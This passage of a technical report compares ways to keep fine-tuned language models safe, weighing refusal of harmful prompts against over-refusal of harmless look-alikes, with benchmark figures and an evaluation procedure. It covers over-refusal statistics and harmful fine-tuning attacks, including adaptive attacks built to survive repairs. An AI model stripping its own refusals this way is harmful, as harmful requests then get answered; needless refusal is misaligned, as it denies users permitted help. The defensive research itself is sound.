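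### XSTest and OR-Bench-hard

Tests of over-refusal often use two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench-hard. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. It also contains unsafe prompts, which researchers leave out when they measure over-refusal. OR-Bench-hard is a subset of about a thousand difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used all 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and a random 500 from OR-Bench-hard, and used the WildGuard classifier to label each answer as a refusal or not.

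The same model can have very different refusal rates on the two benchmarks. In the reported tests, the original Llama-3-8B refused 4.8% of the 250 XSTest prompts and 72.4% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts. Mistral-7B refused 4.8% and 13.0%, and Gemma-2-9B refused 16.0% and 79.0%. A high rate on OR-Bench-hard therefore does not mean that a model refuses most ordinary requests, but it does leave little room for a further increase, so a rise in Llama-3's over-refusal may show up only on XSTest. A fall from 4.8% to zero on XSTest would involve only 12 prompts.

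### Safe LoRA on Llama-3

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how Safe LoRA affects refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. They fine-tuned models on three harmless tasks in a row, then applied Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.5. Safe LoRA replaces the updates that fit the alignment directions poorly. The figures below are averages over three task orders.

Llama-3-8B started with an attack success rate of 5.8% and an over-refusal rate of 72.4% on OR-Bench-hard. Ordinary fine-tuning changed these to 38.3% and 11.1%. After Safe LoRA they were 20.3% and 43.7%.

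Safe LoRA lowered attack success on the fine-tuned Llama-3 by 18 points but raised over-refusal by 33 points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado interpret this as a substantial loss for harmless use. Over-refusal was still 29 points lower than in the original model.

The size of the two changes supports the second reading. Fine-tuning had raised attack success by 32.5 points and lowered over-refusal by 61.3 points. Safe LoRA undid 55% of the increase and 53% of the decrease, so it seems to have moved the model about halfway back to its starting point on both measures. That would be unsurprising if the replacement updates were much smaller than the originals, as they often are under Safe LoRA's formula.

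If Safe LoRA works mainly by undoing training, multiplying every update by a constant below 1 might work just as well. Lee and colleagues compared a projection like Safe LoRA's with this kind of shrinking on Llama-3.1-8B after training on harmful examples. The projection restored more refusals than shrinking the update to the same size, except when an attacker had designed the training to survive such repairs. The direction of the correction can therefore matter as well as its size. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado neither included a shrinkage control nor measured task performance after Safe LoRA, so the correction may also have undone about half of what the model had learned.

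The relevant comparison depends on which model the company would otherwise use. If it would deploy the fine-tuned model without the constraint, the 33-point increase matters, because its users would notice the extra refusals. If it is replacing the original chat model, its users would see fewer mistaken refusals than before, but also more harmful answers.

A single score that combines the two rates depends on which harmless prompts the evaluator chooses. The average of attack success and OR-Bench-hard over-refusal is 39% for the original Llama-3, 32% with Safe LoRA and 25% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the model that gives the most harmful answers looks best. With XSTest in place of OR-Bench-hard, the average is 5% for the original and 21% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the original looks better of the two. It is better to report the two rates separately and decide in advance how much of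 each is acceptable.

### The threshold sweep on Mistral

At the same threshold, Safe LoRA did not make Mistral-7B safer. The model's attack success rate averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.1% before any fine-tuning. Correcting a fixed number of matrices instead, the ten out of 128 that fit the alignment directions worst, made little difference to Mistral (74.7%) or Llama-3 (36.5%).

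Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then varied the threshold for one of Mistral's task orders. The rates come from 240 harmful prompts.

| Setting | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 125 | 52.1% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 186 | 77.5% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 175 | 72.9% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 186 | 77.5% |
| Threshold 1.0 | 121 | 50.4% |

The first three thresholds differ by at most 11 answers, which could be noise. The sweep includes neither over-refusal nor task scores, so it does not show whether a threshold of 1.0, which replaces every update, is useful. If replacing every update nearly deletes the adapters, over-refusal should also return to about 13%, and Mistral should lose most of what it learned. If the method separates safety from the task as intended, the task scores should not drop much. The sweep also skips the thresholds between 0.5 and 1.0, which are the most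 interesting part of the range.

The order of training and correction may have contributed to the poor result at 0.5. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the second and third adapters on top of earlier ones that Safe LoRA had not yet corrected, so correcting the earlier adapters afterwards changed the model that the later ones had been fitted to. An engineer who fine-tunes the same model repeatedly could avoid this by correcting each adapter before training the next.

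### Replay as a comparison

The same experiments included supervised replay, which trains the model on supplied answers to safety examples, and distillation, which trains it to match the original model's output scores on them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each task. Of these 500, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

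| Training | Llama-3-8B: attack success | XSTest | OR-Bench-hard | Mistral-7B: attack success | XSTest | OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
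| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |

Supervised replay nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful answers but raised its over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard from 13.0% to 66.4%. This increase cannot be just a return to the original model's rate, because it ended 53 points above it. On Llama-3, over-refusal rose only 5 points on OR-Bench-hard but fivefold on XSTest, so testing on OR-Bench-hard alone would have missed most of the increase.

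Task scores did not reflect the increase in refusals. The similarity of Mistral's code to the reference answers rose from 9.8 before fine-tuning to 54.1 with task training alone and 53.2 with supervised replay. Llama-3 scored 52.8 with task training alone and 53.4 with supervised replay. A model can therefore learn its tasks equally well while refusing many more harmless requests, so the accuracy figures published for subspace constraints are of little use for judging over-refusal.

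The mix of replayed examples affects the trade-off between over-refusal and attack success. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the combined method with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in two of Mistral's task orders. In one order, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% and attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0% and attack success rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, could also help under a projector, although they could change the model only through the directions the projector leaves free.

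Distillation is the closest of these methods to a subspace constraint, because it is also meant to preserve the original model's behaviour on selected prompts. It brought both models close to their original rates on every measure. The same happened in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, where attack success stayed at 2.1% and over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard went from 79.0% to 82.4%. If an exact projector behaves similarly, it would leave Llama-3 safe but still refusing about 70% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, and leave Mistral answering many harmful requests. This prediction rests on an analogy between methods that differ in two ways, since distillation acts on the model's final outputs and its examples included harmless prompts, whereas a projector acts on each matrix separately.

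### Constraints tested without an over-refusal benchmark

GuardSpace and CWAC, the two methods whose projectors come closest to the exact constraint, have no published over-refusal results to check this prediction against. Zhang and colleagues evaluate GuardSpace by harmful score and task accuracy. Peng and colleagues use both measures for CWAC and add AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of a baseline model. CWAC's AlpacaEval scores ranged from 1.3 points below ordinary fine-tuning to 2.0 points above it across four models. Widespread refusal of everyday instructions would probably have lowered these scores, so they are some evidence against it. But few everyday instructions resemble harmful requests, and a projector should have the most effect on those that do.

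The same gap affects a method that constrains activations instead of weights. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, freeze the whole model and train small edits to its residual stream. For each edited layer they first find a refusal subspace, with an orthogonal projector P_ref onto it. If an edit changes an activation from h to h̃, the training loss includes the penalty

‖P_ref(h̃ − h)‖²,

averaged over the edited positions and the training examples, and added up over layers. Edits at right angles to the refusal subspace incur no penalty.

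RefusalGuard applies its penalty to the new training data, whereas GuardSpace uses recorded harmful prompts. RefusalGuard therefore discourages any increase or decrease in how strongly the training examples activate the refusal directions. On a harmless dataset, this should limit new mistaken refusals of similar requests but also make existing ones harder to remove.

After training on ten harmful examples with the constraint, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 0.9% to 2.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 69–75% for ordinary LoRA. Its accuracy on three general tasks was 6.5 to 9 points lower than with LoRA. Asif and Amiri report refusal rates only for harmful prompts, and these always equal 100% minus the attack success rate, apart from rounding. Their safety and utility measures don't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so part of the safety gain may have come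 from the model becoming more likely to refuse in general.

A refusal rate can be misleading by itself. One of the repairs Lee and colleagues tested on fine-tuned models restored refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of harmless ones.

### Removing mistaken refusals separately

A constraint would be more useful if it protected warranted refusals without also protecting mistaken ones. That is possible only if the two depend on partly different directions. *ProSafePrune* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that they do. It edits a model's weights to reduce over-refusal, without fine-tuning.

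They run three sets of prompts through the model: ordinary harmless instructions, harmful requests, and harmless look-alikes from OR-Bench. For each weight matrix W they find the main output directions for each set, which gives three projectors, Π_s for ordinary instructions, Π_u for harmful requests and Π_p for look-alikes. They then form

Ω = (I − Π_s) Π_u Π_p

and replace W with (I − λΩ)W, where λ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the edit. Reading from right to left, Ω takes the part of an output that lies along the look-alike directions, keeps what also lies along the harmful directions, and discards what ordinary instructions use.

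Suppose a matrix's three output directions represent ordinary content, alarming wording and harmful intent. Ordinary instructions use only the first, look-alikes use the first two, and harmful requests use all three, so Ω picks out only the second. If the model refuses whenever the second and third components add up to more than 1, it refuses both a look-alike with output (1, 2, 0) and a harmful request with output (1, 2, 3). With λ = 1, the edit changes these outputs to (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the model refuses only the harmful request.

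Real subspaces overlap less neatly, so Chen and colleagues edit only some middle layers, where the three kinds of prompt form the clearest clusters. They choose these layers by testing candidates on a small set of look-alikes and harmful prompts. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, with compliance rates converted to over-refusal rates.

| Measure | Test set | Original | After ProSafePrune |
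|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | OR-Bench-hard | 89.0% | 27.0% |
| Over-refusal | PHTest | 38.5% | 5.5% |
| Over-refusal | XSTest | 34.0% | 11.2% |
| Over-refusal | OKTest | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| Refusal of harmful prompts | AdvBench | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Refusal of harmful prompts | JailbreakBench | 96.0% | 94.0% |

The edit removed more than half of the mistaken refusals on every test and lowered the rate of warranted ones by at most two percentage points. The large gain on OR-Bench-hard may be partly due to building the edit with other OR-Bench prompts, but the other three tests come from separate sources. The edit could not be this selective if mistaken and warranted refusals depended on exactly the same directions.

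The separation is still only partial, since the edited model refused more than a quarter of the OR-Bench-hard prompts and complied with a few harmful requests. Almost all the original model's refusals on the two harmful sets may also have been secure, in which case these sets would not reveal a weakening that harder attacks could exploit. Chen and colleagues prove that the edit removes only a small share of each matrix's energy when Ω has a low rank, but a small share can have a large effect on behaviour, as the experiments on deleting refusal directions showed.

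ProSafePrune and a projector could be combined. A projector preserves the behaviour of the model it starts from, so it makes sense to reduce over-refusal with ProSafePrune first. The projectors can then be computed from the edited model's activations on harmful prompts, since activations recorded before the edit would be out of date. Fine-tuning would start from a model that makes fewer mistaken refusals, and the constraint would help to keep it that way. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their edited models, so whether the improvement would survive further training is unknown.

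## Testing a chosen setting before relying on it

The published tests of GuardSpace and CWAC do not measure over-refusal and cover only a few models and tasks. Engineers who want to use such a constraint therefore have to measure harmful answers, task accuracy and over-refusal on their own model and data for every candidate setting.

### The procedure

1. Write down a limit for each of the three outcomes before training anything. Limits set afterwards tend to fit whichever setting already looks attractive.
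2. Measure the original model and a plain fine-tune, meaning one without a constraint. If the plain fine-tune gives hardly any more harmful answers than the original, the task may not need a constraint.
3. Constrain every trained matrix in every layer and sweep the cutoff, for example over energy shares of 90%, 95% and 99%. Record the protected rank k that each share gives in each matrix. If the model still gives many harmful answers at 99%, the recorded prompts are probably too few or too narrow, or the update is too large, and a different choice of layers won't help.
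4. At the best cutoff, drop layers or modules one group at a time for as long as harm stays flat. The engineer can freeze the dropped matrices, which keeps the guarantee, or train them without a projector, which gives it up. Compare each result with the fully constrained model, because a comparison with the previous step would let four increases of one point each pass unnoticed.
5. Discard any setting that another one beats on all three outcomes, then apply the limits.
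6. Train the chosen setting again with new random seeds, and test it on harmful prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

The procedure needs three separate sets of harmful prompts: one to build the projector, one to compare settings and one for the final check.

The figures in the next table are invented. The model has 32 layers and adapters on all seven modules, and each score comes from 1,000 prompts. The limits are at most 6% harmful answers, at least 45% task accuracy and at most 15% over-refusal.

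| Invented setting | Harmful answers | Task accuracy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Plain fine-tune | 35.0% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| A: 90% energy share, every matrix projected | 9.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| B: 95% energy share, every matrix projected | 4.5% | 47.5% | 13.0% |
| C: 99% energy share, every matrix projected | 4.0% | 41.0% | 19.0% |
| D: as B, but with layers 0–15 frozen | 4.8% | 42.0% | 14.0% |
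| E: as B, but with projectors only on the down-projections | 14.0% | 49.5% | 8.0% |

B beats D on all three outcomes, so D is eliminated, though an engineer short of memory might still want it because it needs half as many projectors. None of the other four settings beats another on all three. A and E fail the limit on harmful answers, and C fails the limits on accuracy and over-refusal, which leaves B.

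C's only advantage over B is that it gave five fewer harmful answers out of 1,000. That difference is too small to be meaningful, so B is the better setting even without the limits.

Suppose three new runs of B, tested on new prompts, give 5.1%, 5.9% and 6.4% harmful answers. Some increase over 4.5% is normal, because luck usually accounts for part of the lowest of several noisy scores. If five settings all had a true rate of 3% and the engineer tested each on its own sample of 250 prompts, the lowest score would average a little under 2%. The three new runs average 5.8%, which meets the limit, but the 6.4% run exceeds it. A company releases one trained model, not an average of three, so it would be safer to raise the energy share to 97% and repeat the check.

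*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a sweep of this kind for a method that protects directions among an adapter's parameters. Its safety score (higher is better) averages refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias.

| Energy share | Safety score | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.8 | 62.0 |
| 85% | 84.1 | 61.7 |
| 90% | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| 95% | 85.9 | 59.8 |

Going from 80% to 90% raised safety by 2.4 points and lowered task performance by 0.6 points. Going from 90% to 95% raised safety by only 0.7 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.9 between seeds, and lowered task performance by 1.6 points, about three times its standard deviation between seeds. On these figures, 90% is a sensible setting.

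### Controls

A constrained run may do well for reasons unrelated to the directions it protects. Controls test those other explanations.

The plain fine-tune should match the constrained run in adapter rank, modules, data and number of updates, so that extra capacity cannot explain a gain in accuracy. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made 936 updates per task in their plain runs and 1,032 in their replay runs. To check whether this difference mattered, they trained another set of models with replay's batches and update count but without its safety losses. Average attack success changed by at most 3.3 points and over-refusal by at most 2.9, far less than the main effects of supervised replay.

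If the setting freezes some layers, the control freezes the same number of other layers. This checks whether the model keeps its refusals simply because fewer weights are trainable, as may have happened with Yi-1.5-9B. If the setting applies projectors to only some layers, the control applies the same number of projectors to other layers.

Random directions test whether any restriction of the same rank would help. On average, k random directions out of a matrix's d input directions hold k/d of the energy of any set of inputs. With k = 1,000 and d = 4,096, that is 24% of both the harmful energy and the task energy. The real projector might cover 95% of the harmful energy and much more than 24% of the task energy, so the random control is also a looser constraint. A stricter control would build the projector from ordinary harmless prompts and have it cover the same share of their energy as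 the real projector covers of the harmful energy. If that projector preserved refusals equally well, the harmful prompts would have contributed little beyond general language and the chat format.

The last control shrinks the plain update to the size of the constrained one without changing its direction. It rules out the explanation that the method works only by undoing part of the training. In October 2026 Lee and colleagues published such a comparison for a Safe LoRA-style projection of every update in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested four attacks, each of which trained the model on 100 harmful examples. Two were ordinary fine-tuning, and the other two were designed to defeat a different repair, which deletes the update's two largest directions. The "spread" attack penalised updates that concentrated their energy in one direction, and the "projected" attack deleted the two largest directions every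 25 steps during training. The table gives refusal rates on harmful prompts.

| Repair | Share of update size left | Seven modules, 5 epochs | Attention only, 3 epochs | Spread attack | Projected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2–6% |
| Projection | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Shrinkage to the same size | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
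| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–78% | 94–96% |

The direction of the projection mattered after ordinary fine-tuning but not after the two adaptive attacks, probably because the attacks produced smaller updates. Their average size was about 0.23, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary five-epoch run. Cutting a small update by nine tenths may leave too little to suppress refusal, whichever directions remain. An engineer who had tested only the adaptive attacks would have credited the projection with an effect that shrinking the update also achieves.

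### How many prompts and seeds

If a model answers a share p of n test prompts harmfully, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Zhang and colleagues do not state how many harmful prompts they used to test GuardSpace. All their harmful scores except one (15.80% for AsFT) are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests 250 prompts, since one answer out of 250 is 0.4%. Anyone who relies on these figures should confirm that number. With 250 prompts, a score of 3% has a standard error of 1.1 points. GuardSpace's scores of 2.4% and 3.6% would then represent six and nine harmful answers, and the 1.2-point gap between them would have a standard error of 1.5 points. That gap would equal two standard errors with about 1,600 prompts per model.

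Other researchers use more harmful prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses 700 harmful prompts and the same classifier as GuardSpace, but only 200 examples per task. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses 1,000 of each, with a different model as judge.

| Source | Harmful prompts | Standard error at 3% | Task examples | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
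| Zhang and colleagues | 250 (inferred) | 1.1 points | 500 for GSM8K (inferred) | 2.2 points |
| *Beyond Average Safety* | 700 | 0.6 points | 200 | 3.5 points |
| *Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* | 1,000 | 0.5 points | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

If a model gives no harmful answers to 250 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

Testing both models on the same prompts gives a more precise comparison, because prompts on which they agree cancel out. In the invented table, B gave 45 harmful answers and C gave 40. Suppose both models answered the same 35 prompts harmfully. They then disagree on 15 prompts, with B alone giving a harmful answer on ten and C alone on five, and the standard error of the difference is about √15/1,000, or 0.4 points. Testing each model on a separate set of 1,000 prompts would take the same number of answers but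 give a standard error of 0.9 points. Even with shared prompts, the gap of 0.5 points could still be due to chance.

Testing on more prompts does not reduce the differences between training runs, which can be large. In GuardSpace, the ordinary LoRA baseline scored 56% (lower is safer) when 10% of the training data was harmful, but 34% when 15% was harmful. Sampling error on 250 prompts cannot explain a fall of 22 points, and more harmful data should not make a model safer, so the fall probably came from chance differences between the two training runs.

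In most of the experiments by Lee and colleagues, a new seed changed the training examples, the adapter's starting values, the batch order and the choice of test prompts, so the range of results across seeds combines all these sources of variation. To see how much training itself varies, the engineer should keep the test prompts fixed and change only the training seed.

The final check should also use more than one set of harmful prompts, because a repair can look almost complete on one set and fall short on others. After Lee and colleagues repaired 12 damaged models by removing the top two directions, the average refusal rate was within 1.5 points of the original models' rate on AdvBench, but 6.9 points below it on HarmBench and 12 points below it on StrongREJECT.

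### Scoring refusals and unsafe answers separately

Some evaluations count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", while others use a classifier to judge whether the answer is unsafe. Lee and colleagues applied both methods to 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, using Llama-Guard as the classifier, and got conflicting results for 9,653 (10.6%). Llama-Guard rated 8,917 of these safe although they contained no refusal phrase. It rated the other 736 unsafe although they did contain one, as could happen when a model apologises and then complies.

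Treating every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful would have overstated the unsafe rate by about nine points on average. The error was larger when the lower layers were frozen, because freezing them made safe answers without a refusal phrase far more common. Counting refusals alone would therefore have hidden most of the safety benefit of freezing.

The phrase search can count broken text as a refusal. For example, endless repetition of "I cannot" counts as refusing, and it also passes a fluency check that measures how predictable the text is. Of 28,417 answers counted as fluent refusals, 1,273 were degenerate, nearly all from one control experiment.

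The classifier's errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of safe ones. A model that never answers harmfully would score 2%, and one with a true rate of 3% would score 4.6%. Scores of 2% or 3%, like many of GuardSpace's, could therefore consist largely of false alarms. Reading every flagged answer would show how many are actually harmful, and at these rates there would be fewer than ten to read per model.

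The threshold also affects the score. *Beyond Average Safety* uses a classifier that gives a probability for each category of harm, and it counts an answer as harmful if the highest probability exceeds 0.4. The paper also reports percentiles of that highest probability, up to the 99th, which can show that a model's answers have moved closer to the threshold without crossing it.

An engineer should report the refusal rate and the unsafe rate on harmful prompts separately, along with the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that no one has checked their automated labels by hand, so the judges' error rates on their models are unknown. Reading a hundred or so answers on which the two scores disagree would give a rough estimate of those rates.

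### Harder training data and higher learning rates

A setting that works on clean data may fail when a customer's file contains harmful examples. The next table compares harmful scores from two published sweeps on Llama-2-7B. The GuardSpace models were trained on 1,000 examples based on GSM8K, and the CWAC models on SST-2.

| Harmful share of training data | LoRA | GuardSpace | Full fine-tuning | CWAC |
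|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 2.8% | – | – |
| 5% | 40.8% | 1.2% | 72.7% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 3.6% | 78.9% | 20.0% |
| 15% | 34.0% | 2.8% | – | – |
| 20% | 60.0% | 2.4% | 74.9% | 22.6% |
| 50% | – | – | 82.0% | 30.8% |

GuardSpace's score stayed between 1.2% and 3.6% with no trend, and differences that small could easily be sampling error. Its task accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 28.6%, also without a clear trend. With 500 test problems, the highest and lowest scores among five equally good models would typically differ by four or five points by chance alone.

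CWAC's score nearly doubled as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 10%, and it reached 30.8% at a 50% share, while accuracy stayed near 94%. Two differences between the methods probably contribute. CWAC leaves most of the trained matrices without a projector, and its runs may have contained five times as many harmful examples at the same share. Peng and colleagues took the harmful training examples from the collection they assembled to assess safety. They describe the test prompts as unseen, but anyone repeating the sweep should check that the two sets do not overlap.

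CWAC's harmful score also roughly doubled as the learning rate rose, and AsFT's rose from 47 to 82. CWAC's lowest score in that sweep, 35, is far above its average of 10.8 in the main Llama-2 test, so the trend is more useful than the scores themselves. Accuracy reached 98% at moderate to high rates, so an engineer who tuned the learning rate for accuracy alone could choose a rate at which the constraint has already weakened.

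The chosen setting is therefore worth testing again with twice the learning rate, twice the number of epochs and a few proportions of harmful examples that a real customer file might contain. The aim is to find the point at which the setting first exceeds the harm limit. If outsiders can choose the training data, the test should also include harmful examples written differently from the recorded prompts, such as requests in another language, because a projector protects least against these.

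### Several tasks in a row

Companies often fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and the damage can add up. SafeAnchor addresses this case. It starts with 500 safety examples, which include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example it computes g, the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the adapter's parameters. The average of ggᵀ is called the empirical Fisher information matrix. Its main eigenvectors are the parameter changes that would affect the safe answers most, and about eight of them held 90% of the total. With these as the columns of V, strict projection replaces each task gradient h with

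h − VVᵀh.

A relaxed version of the constraint restores part of what the full constraint removes, and restores more in layers where the safety gradients are small. SafeAnchor also penalises changes to the model's output probabilities on the safety examples. After each task, it tests the model on 200 separate harmful prompts. If refusals have fallen more than 5% below the original rate, it briefly trains the model on a mixture of task data and safety examples. It then recomputes the eigenvectors and merges them with the old ones.

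Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding data in that order. The results below are averages over five seeds.

| Version | Safety score | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Full method | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full method without updating the subspace | 80.1 | 61.0 |

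Projection accounts for most of the benefit. Relaxing it improved the task score, as expected. It also improved safety, which is surprising because a relaxed projection lets training change the protected directions again. One possible reason is that strict projection forced larger changes elsewhere. Updating the subspace after each task added about five points of safety, so a subspace computed once became less accurate as the model changed.

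After two further tasks, finance and science, the safety score was 81.6 with SafeAnchor and 24.9 with plain LoRA. SafeAnchor slows the decline to about two points per task. In a separate test that added automatically generated suffixes meant to break refusals, the SafeAnchor model trained on all three tasks refused 78.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 31.2% for plain LoRA.

The effect on refusals is hard to judge from the combined safety score. Refusal counts for a third of the score, so even a fall from 100% to zero would lower it by only 33 points. Plain LoRA lost 48 points over three tasks, so at least 14 of them must have come from truthfulness and bias. The tests also don't measure over-refusal, even though some of the training examples reward refusing.

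The published algorithm starts a new adapter for every task. A stored direction describes changes to entries of one adapter's matrices A and B, but the same change to B affects the model differently when the next adapter starts with new random values in A. Anyone who copies the method should check how well directions stored from one adapter apply to the next. An input-side projector avoids this problem because it acts on the inputs of the original weight matrix, whichever adapter is in use.

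Task order can strongly affect safety. In the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B after plain training on the same three tasks ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending only on their order. Science questions raised the rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the orders that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. Order hardly affected SafeAnchor, whose final safety score ranged from 83.9 to 85.2. An engineer should test the planned sequence if it is known, and several sequences if it is not. After each stage, the model should meet the same limits relative to the original model, since limits relative to the previous stage would let small declines add up.

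### Computing cost

Building the projectors takes less time than training. For CWAC on Llama-2-7B, Peng and colleagues report that the decomposition took about 18 minutes on one Nvidia A800 GPU. An epoch of full fine-tuning took 44 to 46 minutes with CWAC and 42 without it, an increase of 5% to 10%. Some of that extra time goes to the activation penalty, which runs harmful prompts through the model at every step. The penalty also needs a separate network that took 6.5 hours to train. A user who wants only the projector can skip both.

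The 18 minutes cover only the down-projections in some middle layers. Decomposition time grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's input size, so a down-projection with 11,008 inputs takes about 19 times as long as a matrix with 4,096. Adding the three smaller projectors in each layer would increase the time by about 15%. If CWAC covered about seven layers, an estimate based on its memory use, projecting every matrix in all 32 layers would take roughly an hour and a half.

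SafeAnchor takes longer because it repeats the work for every task. Guo, Wu and Yiu report 12 minutes per task to find the subspace, 18% more time per training step and five minutes for each safety check. A three-task sequence took nearly eight hours per seed on two Nvidia A100 GPUs.

Most of the compute needed to choose a setting goes to training runs. The invented example needs one plain fine-tune, five candidate settings, two trained controls (other layers and random directions) and three confirmation runs. The shrinkage control needs no training run because it only rescales the plain update. At CWAC's speed, eleven runs of three epochs would take about 25 hours on one GPU, plus the time to generate and score the answers. The engineer needs to decompose each activation covariance only once, because the cutoffs differ only in how many of the same eigenvectors they protect. Computing the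 unprotected harmful energy and the available share of task energy for each cutoff requires no training, so the engineer can use these measures to rule out poor candidates before the first run.
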